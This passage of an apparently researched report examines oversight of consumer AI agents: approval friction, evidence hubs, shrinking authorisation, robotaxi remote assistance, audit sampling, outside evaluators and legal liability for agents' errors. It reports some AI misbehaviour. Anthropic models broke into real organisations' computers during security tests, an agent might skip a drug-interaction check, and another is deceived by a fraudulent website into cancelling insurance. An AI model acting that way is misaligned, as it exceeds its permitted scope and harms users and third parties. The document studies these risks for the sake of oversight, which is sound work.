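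The objection holds against checking every action, but it is much weaker against checking only a few serious ones. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a week and two of them could cause real trouble. Asking the user to approve all 40 would mean more than 2,000 requests a year, and the user would soon stop reading them. Asking about only those two would mean about 100 requests a year, which would take little time and which the user would be more likely to consider. Spending limits and automated checks can cover most of the other actions without interrupting anyone. As with the email to the doctor, the difficulty is identifying which actions need the user's approval.

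Convenience also seems to matter less to people as the agent gets more freedom. In the FCA's analysis of what made people willing to use each version of the service, saving time ranked first of eight benefits when the AI only recommended or asked permission. When it acted alone, saving time fell to seventh, and feeling less stressed about money and making fewer mistakes came top. Customers may therefore place little value on the time a deployer saves them by removing every check.

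Friction burdens some people more than others. The CMA hopes that agents will help consumers who find markets difficult, including vulnerable people. Someone who relies on an agent because they can't read well gains nothing from a confirmation in small print, and may press "approve" just to make it go away. Defibrillators give spoken instructions, and an agent could read its questions aloud too.

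## Oversight by people other than the user

Even with a well-designed interface, users will miss some errors because they don't know enough to recognise them. An external overseer's options for dealing with these errors depend largely on when the overseer steps in.

| When | Overseer | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before an action | A professional who approves it | Doctors approving renewals in Utah | Slow, costly and prone to approval fatigue |
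| Before an action | A check against an authoritative record | A pharmacy database confirming an existing prescription | Covers only facts that somebody records |
| During an action | A remote operator | Waymo's remote staff | Usually depends on the agent asking for help |
| After an action | A reviewer or auditor | Monthly sampling of prescriptions | Rarely sees rare errors |
| After an action | An incident investigator | Britain's planned inspectors for automated vehicles | Depends on someone noticing the harm |

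Overseers who review an agent's actions before it takes them can prevent harm, but only in the cases they check. Those who review actions afterwards don't need to check as many cases, but they mostly protect later users.

### Outside evidence at the point of action

A hospital does not follow every step of a doctor's reasoning. It requires certain facts to be in place before the doctor prescribes a dangerous drug. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes treating AI agents the same way. The agent may plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would have to go through these steps:

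1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts three independent services: the patient's health records, a drug-interaction checker and the register of licences to prescribe controlled drugs. Each signs its answer digitally, together with the request number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. The rule refuses the request if, for example, the interaction checker has not cleared the drug.
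4. If everything passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent a pass for that one action. It records the decision either way.

An agent that skipped the interaction check could not hide this by forging the checker's signature or reusing last month's clearance. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that software monitoring the agent's behaviour might not detect a problem, since the agent would be using the right tool with plausible details. Only an outside source can show whether the two medicines interact. The patient also doesn't have to do anything, which makes the method attractive for lay users.

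A signed answer can still be wrong. The interaction checker compares only the medicines it has on record, so it could clear a blood thinner for someone who also takes ibuprofen from the supermarket. Facts can change between the check and the action, though a short expiry time limits this risk. The hub also cannot check whether the user wanted the action, so it might not have stopped the Boston traveller's Sunday ticket. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but has not measured whether it prevents errors in practice.

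The design seems particularly useful for actions that are harmless in some circumstances and disastrous in others. For example, the hub could require signed confirmation that a replacement home insurance policy was in force before an agent cancelled the old one. That would remove most of the danger without anyone having to judge the user's situation. But somebody has to choose which actions need evidence and write a rule for each. The evidence also has to come from a reliable source, and most emails have no such source.

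### Authority that shrinks and recovers

Evidence about one prescription doesn't show whether the agent should still be prescribing. Its developer may have replaced the model since the last test, or the conditions it works in may have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes continually adjusting an agent's authority to match the current evidence.

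Under this scheme, the person or organisation the agent acts for sets a ceiling on what it may ever do. Within that ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable. For example, a genuine, up-to-date test report is valid, but it isn't applicable if it concerns an earlier version of the model. When something changes, the system identifies which evidence depended on it and recalculates the agent's authority. New evidence can increase that authority again, but never beyond the ceiling.

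Shajari's main example is an agent that trades shares. Its evaluators tested it in fairly calm markets, but then a severe disruption hit. The tests no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system could lower the agent's trading limits, require a human to approve each trade, or only let the agent make recommendations.

Orders already in the queue need a separate check. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority. If the system approved an order in state 41 and the limits then tightened, creating state 42, a checkpoint just before the trade would reject the order. The agent would have to request approval again under the new limits.

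Under a rule like this, switching Doctronic's AI to a new model could limit it to recommending renewals until doctors had checked enough of its work. But if the switch happened on a Friday, some patients might run out of medicine over the weekend.

Shajari tested the scheme with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can enforce such rules, but not that it prevents harm. The scheme also responds only to changes that someone has thought to connect to the evidence.

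Regulators can respond to surprises, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's taxis from freeways. One taxi had tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. The authorities had reduced the taxis' permission without cancelling it, so the taxis kept running on local roads. Waymo's recall filings, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, list 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The response was fairly quick, partly because a taxi in a closed lane is easy to see. An agent that leaves people uninsured could continue doing so for much longer before anyone intervened.

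### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

People oversee driverless taxis remotely during journeys, but they don't watch every car. They mostly respond to requests for help, which a car sends when it cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to. The remote assistant might identify what is blocking the road or approve a route around it. The car's software normally keeps control of the steering and brakes.

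Some companies give their staff more control over their cars than others do. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says its staff do not drive remotely. A few can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

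In the same month, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per assistant per hour, so each ride could have had less than two minutes of a person's attention on average. Remote assistants on this scale cannot fully supervise the cars, and they respond when a car's software requests help.

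A helpline doesn't catch errors that the car fails to detect. The taxis that entered closed lanes may well have classified the lanes as open, in which case they would not have requested help. The same problem arises with software agents, since many are still poor at telling their failures from their successes.

Assistants can also introduce errors. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that a Waymo taxi had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This single incident doesn't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that a human and a machine can each rely on the other to catch a mistake.

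Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its assistants overseas, with foreign driving licences. This seems a reasonable concern, because local knowledge matters when an assistant is asked whether a car may pass a school bus. The office's worry about delays is harder to assess. Waymo's average one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those overseas. Research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice, and a 250-millisecond delay matters much less when the car has already stopped.

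Every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars need help. This is the most important figure, because without it nobody outside the companies can judge whether they have enough assistants. If each of 3,000 cars needed one minute of help an hour, that would keep 50 assistants busy, and 70 would be enough. But if a power cut switched off the traffic lights and every car needed help at once, about 42 out of 43 would have to wait. A taxi can usually wait at the side of the road, though a street full of stationary taxis could block an ambulance.

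Deployers of software agents will face the same staffing problem if they promise to escalate difficult cases to a human. An authority should ask how many cases the staff can handle on a bad day as well as on an average one.

### What sampling can find

Once an agent can act without prior approval, reviewers often check only a sample of its decisions. In the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, for example, doctors will review 5–10% of renewals.

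Suppose five cases are bad and reviewers check a random 10% of all cases. Each bad case has a 90% chance of going unchecked. The chance that all five go unchecked is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so reviewers have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one. For that chance to reach 90%, there would have to be about 22 bad cases.

| Share of cases reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of five bad cases | Bad cases needed for a 90% chance of seeing one |
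| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 50% | 97% | 4 |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad case they review. If they recognise only half, checking a 10% sample is no better than checking a 5% sample without error.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. For example, a service that handled 5,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous error in every 10,000 would make six a year. Doctors who reviewed 10% of the renewals would read 6,000 cases a year and still have a 53% chance of seeing none of the six, so a year without a detected error would be weak evidence that the service was safe. On average, they would take 20 months to find the first dangerous error, by which time ten would have occurred.

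Sampling works much better against a fault that affects many people. In the earlier example, a bad update led the AI to wrongly renew 20,000 prescriptions. A 10% sample would probably include one of the first 22, but to catch the fault early, the doctor would have to review the sample promptly and recognise the error. If reviews were monthly, many more patients could receive the wrong medicine before anyone checked.

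Reviewers can improve their chances of finding serious faults by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prescription renewals are for blood thinners. A random sample of 100 renewals would include about five. For the same effort, doctors could check all 50 and use the other 50 reviews on a random sample of the rest. They should keep some random reviews because the next serious fault may involve a medicine that nobody was worried about.

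Software can also screen every case and pass the suspicious ones to a person. This covers far more cases than human sampling, but its effectiveness depends on what the software checks.

### Logs and incident reports

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents.

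The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

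The logs had contained evidence of the January incident for months before anyone found it. Preparing material for an outsider helped to uncover the incident, though the outsider had not found it. The final search was very thorough, but it used one of the company's models to judge the behaviour of others, and that model could overlook the same problems as the models it was judging.

For an agent that serves lay users, a useful log would record the user's instructions, the permissions in force, the model version, each action and any outside evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen's design makes such a log difficult to alter unnoticed. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous ones, so changing an old entry would create a visible mismatch with later entries. However, the design cannot supply information that the log left out.

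Investigators also need to know which agent acted. If 300 customers of ten banks complain about strange transfers, each bank may treat its share as unrelated mistakes. If every transfer carried an identifier for the agent and its version, investigators could see that all 300 customers were using the same update. This is a further reason for agents to identify themselves instead of logging in with the user's password.

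Incident reports can uncover harm that sampling missed, but only if someone connects the harm with the agent. Hospitals could ask about AI prescribing when they admit a patient with internal bleeding, much as they already ask about medicines.

Reports also help others only if they arrive in time. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which an officer signalled a Waymo taxi to stop. The taxi stopped, then lost sight of the officer, moved forward and hit another car. Waymo began updating its fleet in mid-September, but the recall filing did not appear until November. An earlier filing could have let another company whose cars made the same mistake learn from the crash six months sooner.

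**Privacy risks.** A full log of a personal agent's work might contain the user's medical history, bank payments and private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. A company could misuse the log, and it would be extremely valuable to a thief. Using the same identifier everywhere would also let shops and advertisers link a person's purchases.

Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy but could destroy evidence a user needs. The Boston traveller's best argument, for example, depends on a conversation from the day before the booking. A sensible compromise might be to keep a short record of each action for several years and the full conversation for a few months, locked unless the user complains or an investigator has legal grounds to open it. The agent could also use a different identifier with each business, so that only the deployer could link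 them.

Outside evidence can sometimes reduce how much data anyone needs to keep. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the interaction checker reports whether it has cleared the drug and whether the drug is controlled, so the hub doesn't need the patient's whole medical history to confirm later that the check took place.

### Who pays and chooses the overseer

An overseer who finds a serious fault may cost the company a lot of money, so it matters who pays the overseer, who chooses them and who can end the arrangement. For example, Utah's medical board chose the doctor who oversees Nolla's reviews, while Doctronic's reviewers work for Doctronic.

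AI developers have begun inviting outsiders to examine their safety work. These evaluators mostly study catastrophic risks rather than booking errors, but they face the same difficulties as anyone who checks a consumer agent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who manage that partnership have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

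METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its access to Anthropic has grown considerably in 2026.

| METR's work | What it could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
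| --- | --- | --- |
| Review published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither |
| Assessment published in November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |
| Team of six working inside the company | Offices, company computers and internal systems, but no customer data | No veto over findings, but can require narrowly defined redactions |

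The October review shows why access matters. Anthropic's report had concluded that misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

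Even so, they had seen only what Anthropic chose to write down. The November assessment went further because METR could examine the company's data and question its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

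Deeper access made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help competitors develop AI faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy in this case, but it would be a much weaker reason for withholding how often a shopping agent buys the wrong item.

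Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team is banned from seeing customer data. The ban protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the team from studying what happened to particular users. An overseer of consumer agents would need some way to study individual cases, such as examining the records of users who had agreed to it.

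*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm. The criticism of METR's authority is the most persuasive, because METR has published unwelcome findings despite those ties but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) similarly judges that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

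Ajeya Cotra of METR worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make standard claims about catastrophic risk that anyone could verify. Consumer agents should be easier to audit. An auditor could test a claim such as "The agent always asks before giving out your address" in an afternoon, and it would be reasonable to require deployers to list such claims before launch.

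Regulators are usually more independent than any of these evaluators, but they may know less. The ICO depends on Meta's voluntary reports about Muse. Voluntary disclosure can fail, as it did in Markey's investigation, when the companies answered many of his questions but refused to say how often their cars need help. California's regulators had more leverage over Waymo because they could take its cars off the freeways. Authorities that license AI agents could use the same leverage to require regular figures on errors, escalations and human interventions as a condition of the licence, as Utah does with Doctronic's monthly reports.

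## Who answers when an agent causes harm

External overseers will miss some errors too, and somebody then has to bear the loss. People normally look for whoever was at fault, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be no such person.

### The responsibility gap

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps learning from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

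1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it departs from the manual.
3. Neither of them can predict what a machine will do if it learns while it works, and such a machine cannot learn without making some errors.
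4. Often no expert can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has better information than they do, or exists precisely because no expert is available.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The fourth premise describes lay users' position well. The third fits today's agents less well, since most language models do not keep learning from their work after release. But agents are still unpredictable because they choose their own means, so the argument still holds with a small change.

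Most replies dispute the first premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI law and ethics, imagines a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but can still be responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive anyway. Similarly, a company that releases an agent knowing that it will sometimes go wrong can be responsible for an error it had no chance to stop. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon when they could have left it switched off.

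Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He thought that knowing how often lifts go wrong does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. His point is more convincing about blame than about compensation, because a company that handles a million insurance policies can estimate how many it will mishandle and set money aside, even if none of its employees is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

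The reply has its own weakness, because lay users also switch the machine on. The handbook chapter names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious person to blame for a crash, since they should know that such cars sometimes hit people. But that is about all a passenger knows, while the company knows how often its cars crash and in what conditions, and can do something about both. Knowledge of the risk and the ability to reduce it seem a better guide to responsibility than who switched the machine on.

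The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. It argues that this need not be a disaster, because engineers can stop the error from happening again and society can honour a victim without finding a culprit, for example by holding a funeral. But neither would help someone who needs money to repair a house.

### Blame for the nearest human

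When an automated system causes harm, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and found that blame tends to fall on a human who had only limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

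A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame for looking away from the road, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

When an agent asks its user to confirm an action, the user becomes the nearest human to blame if the action causes harm. Britain prevents this kind of blame in self-driving cars by giving the "user-in-charge" legal immunity, but users of software agents have no equivalent protection.

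Companies can also escape responsibility by knowing too little. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a fault, while a firm that barely looks can plead ignorance. They doubt that anyone in an AI supply chain has both full knowledge and full control. They would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, and hold its suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. This divides responsibility sensibly between companies, but Reed and colleagues are writing about duties to regulators, and an injured person also needs to know whom to sue.

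### Whose act was it?

An AI agent cannot pay damages, so a court has to attribute its actions to a person or a company. The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. A page linked in the same reply gave the correct rule.

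Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

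The decision does not bind other courts, but authorities elsewhere have also refused to let organisations blame their software. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, Reed and colleagues report. In California, a law in force since January 2026 rules out the defence that the AI was to blame, whether the defendant built, altered or only used the system, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

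Attribution helped Moffatt because the chatbot represented the airline. A personal agent represents its user, so attribution can work against the user. If the agent cancels an insurance policy, the insurer will treat the cancellation as the customer's own decision. The model law on automated contracting that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 would usually lead to the same result. But it covers only the contract between the user and the other party, so it does not settle whether the deployer must compensate the user.

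A user harmed by an AI agent might argue that its deployer, which is a legal person, agreed to act on the user's behalf and owes them an agent's duties. PYMNTS reports that a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on a similar theory, that screening software from the American company Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used it. This could make Workday directly liable. No court seems to have settled whether the argument works for a consumer's personal agent.

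### What a claimant has to prove

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty for a lay user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | The business the agent represents | The agent appeared to act for that business | The user's own agent represents the user |
| Contract and consumer law | The deployer | The deployer broke a promise or a duty under the contract, and this caused the loss | One bad result does not prove a lack of care |
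| Negligence | Anyone who was careless | A duty of care, a breach of it, and a foreseeable loss that the breach caused | Courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused a kind of damage the law covers | The law covers few kinds of damage |

Under UK contract and consumer law, a deployer's terms cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable skill and care, and a court can strike down an unfair limit on compensation. The claimant doesn't need to identify which part of the software failed, but usually has to show that a careful deployer would have prevented the error. Only people who have a contract with the deployer can bring this kind of claim. If a man uses an agent on his own account to manage his mother's bills, she may not have one.

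**Negligence.** The main guide to English law on this question is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by a government-backed group of lawyers. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 and sees no general need for a new liability regime. The Taskforce thinks that the developer or deployer of an AI system would very probably be liable for harm caused by its autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception would leave a gap in the law in the same place as the one in the handbook chapter.

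The statement does not bind the courts, and claimants still have a good deal to prove. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model probably does not owe a duty of care for uses it could not have foreseen. The maker of a tool for one purpose, such as reading medical scans, is more exposed to liability. When nobody can show why a system made a decision, the court may draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep the relevant records. This gives companies a reason to keep logs and partly offsets their incentive to remain ignorant.

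An employer is often liable for an employee's mistakes even when it was not careless itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this rule applies only to the acts of a legal person, so it does not make a deployer liable for an AI's mistakes. However, an organisation can still be liable without being careless if it has a duty that it cannot pass to anyone else. For example, an NHS hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to the patient even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to recover the money from the tool's developer. Patients whose hospital uses an AI are therefore in a better position than people who use a similar app at home.

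US courts have even less to guide them, because liability is largely a matter for each state. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law are influential in court, began a project on civil liability for AI. Courts have decided too few cases for the institute to summarise existing law, so it is drafting principles that courts will be free to ignore.

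### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this rule to software. It applies to products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind.

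Software counts as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that services in general remain outside the directive. The directive should therefore cover an AI agent, but probably not a human adviser who uses one.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, how the company presented the product, its ability to keep learning, and the specific needs of the people it is intended for. The last factor could help lay users a great deal. For example, an agent might be defective if the company sells it to people who wouldn't understand its confirmation screen, even if a programmer would.

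The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Disclosure must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
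- **Presumption of a defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Presumption of causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
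- **Help with complex technology.** If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the system is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. One of them will also be weaker until December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems begin to apply. Before then, failing to meet those duties cannot count against a company.

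The rules on defences account for products that change after sale. A company normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes the victim, although the victim's own fault may. The company cannot limit its liability through its terms and conditions.

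Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under their control. This could matter a lot for AI, because a developer might argue that no existing test would have revealed how its agent would behave. The person harmed would then face a version of Matthias's gap.

The Directive's greatest limitation for users of agents is that it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A patient injured because an agent prescribed the wrong medicine may have a claim, but a traveller whose agent bought the wrong ticket has none under the Directive.

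**Late national laws.** Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, but only Hungary had done so by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. People generally cannot rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company, so claimants in late countries may have to wait for the national law. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day warns that a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

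In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims under national law, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. People whose losses are purely financial must therefore rely on national law without this help.

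The UK may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products under its strict liability law, which currently covers AI mainly when it is part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed the change on 8 October 2026. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and it expects to report late in 2027, so any new law is not imminent.

### A cancelled policy and a flooded house

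Suppose a pensioner in York asks an AI agent to look for cheaper home insurance. The agent cancels her old policy, but no valid new policy replaces it. Six weeks later the river floods her ground floor. The old policy would have paid £60,000 for repairs.

The same loss could have four different causes. In the first, the user asked only for quotes, and the agent misread this as an instruction to switch policies. In the second, the agent bought a fake policy from a fraudulent website and then cancelled her real one. In the third, an update had removed the step where the agent asked her before cancelling anything. In the fourth, she ignored the agent's warning that she was about to become uninsured.

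| Cause | Old insurer | Deployer, under the contract | Developer, in negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread instruction | Probably pays nothing | Probably pays if a simple check would have prevented the error | Unlikely to pay |
| Deceptive website | Probably pays nothing | Pays if a careful deployer would have checked the seller | Unlikely to pay, unless it hid a known weakness |
| Update removed a confirmation | Probably pays nothing | Very likely to pay, unless it had put in an equally good safeguard | Might pay if it made the change itself |
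| Ignored warning | Probably pays nothing | Pays a reduced sum, or nothing | Very unlikely to pay |

The insurer has a good defence in each case, because it received an ordinary cancellation from the user's account. Her claim against the insurer would be stronger if it had reason to suspect a mistake. She could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and decides what is fair in the circumstances. But the Ombudsman can generally consider a complaint about the deployer only if the deployer was carrying out a regulated financial activity, and cancelling a policy may not be one.

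Even a careful deployer's agent will sometimes misread a request, so the mistake alone may not prove a breach. The user's best argument is that the deployer could have designed the agent never to cancel a home insurance policy until another was in force, and a court can understand that omission without knowing anything about language models.

The fraudster behind the deceptive website owes her the whole £60,000 but has probably disappeared. The deployer might argue that the fraud was an independent crime. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce compares an AI developer with a knife manufacturer, which is not usually liable when a criminal uses its knife. The comparison fits this case poorly because the criminal deceived the agent instead of using it as a weapon. Deception is a well-known danger for agents that browse the web, and the deployer could have checked whether the seller appeared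 on the Financial Conduct Authority's public register.

Her case is strongest over the update, because the deployer deliberately removed a protection by dropping the confirmation. She would have to show that she would have refused if the agent had asked, which a court would probably believe if she had no other policy. She also needs to know that the confirmation once existed, but the evidence is on the deployer's servers, and a lay user may never have noticed the change. If the developer caused the problem by altering the model, the deployer would still have to answer to her and could then try to recover its loss from the developer.

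A court can reduce compensation when claimants are partly to blame for their losses. Mishcon de Reya gives the Taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous. If the court found the pensioner one-third to blame, she would receive £40,000. Her share of the blame would depend heavily on how clear the warning was. She might recover very little if she read "Your home will have no insurance after midnight" and did nothing for six weeks. But if the same information was in the ninth paragraph of an email about "policy status", she would hardly be at fault for ignoring it.

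Strict product liability would not help her in any of the four versions. In the UK, it does not cover software sold on its own. Even in an EU country that had adopted the Directive, it would not cover her loss. The agent did not damage her house, which the river would have flooded anyway, and the Directive does not cover the loss of an insurer's payment.

The result would be very different if the agent had turned off her heating in January and a frozen pipe had burst. EU law would make the manufacturer of a defective agent pay for that property damage, even if the manufacturer had been careful and even if a deceptive website had contributed. The two mistakes could be equally foolish and each cost her £60,000, so it is hard to see why her protection should depend on which one the agent made.

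She could be worse off in the United States. If the deployer's terms were like Meta's American ones, they would generally limit her claim to $250, unless she could persuade a court not to enforce the limit.

### Strict liability or shared liability

One solution is to make deployers strictly liable for serious errors, including those that cause only financial loss. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives a general reason for strict liability. A company that is liable only for carelessness doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen when it is careful, so it may expand a risky activity too far. Strict liability makes it count those accidents as a cost.

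Suppose a deployer handles a million insurance changes a year. It takes every reasonable precaution, but ten customers still lose £60,000 each. If it is liable only for carelessness, those ten people bear the whole £600,000. If it is strictly liable, it can cover the cost by charging every customer 60p more. Most people would probably prefer to pay the 60p. Strict liability also removes much of the advantage of not knowing about a fault, because the deployer has to pay either way.

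Deployers have some reasonable objections to strict liability. They may know little about the model they rent, and A&O Shearman describes them as a "squeezed middle" that owes compensation to customers but may be unable to recover it from a powerful developer. Small companies might leave the market. Strict liability also needs a clear definition of an error. An agent that leaves a house uninsured has plainly made one, but an agent that books a dull hotel may have made a reasonable choice that the user dislikes.

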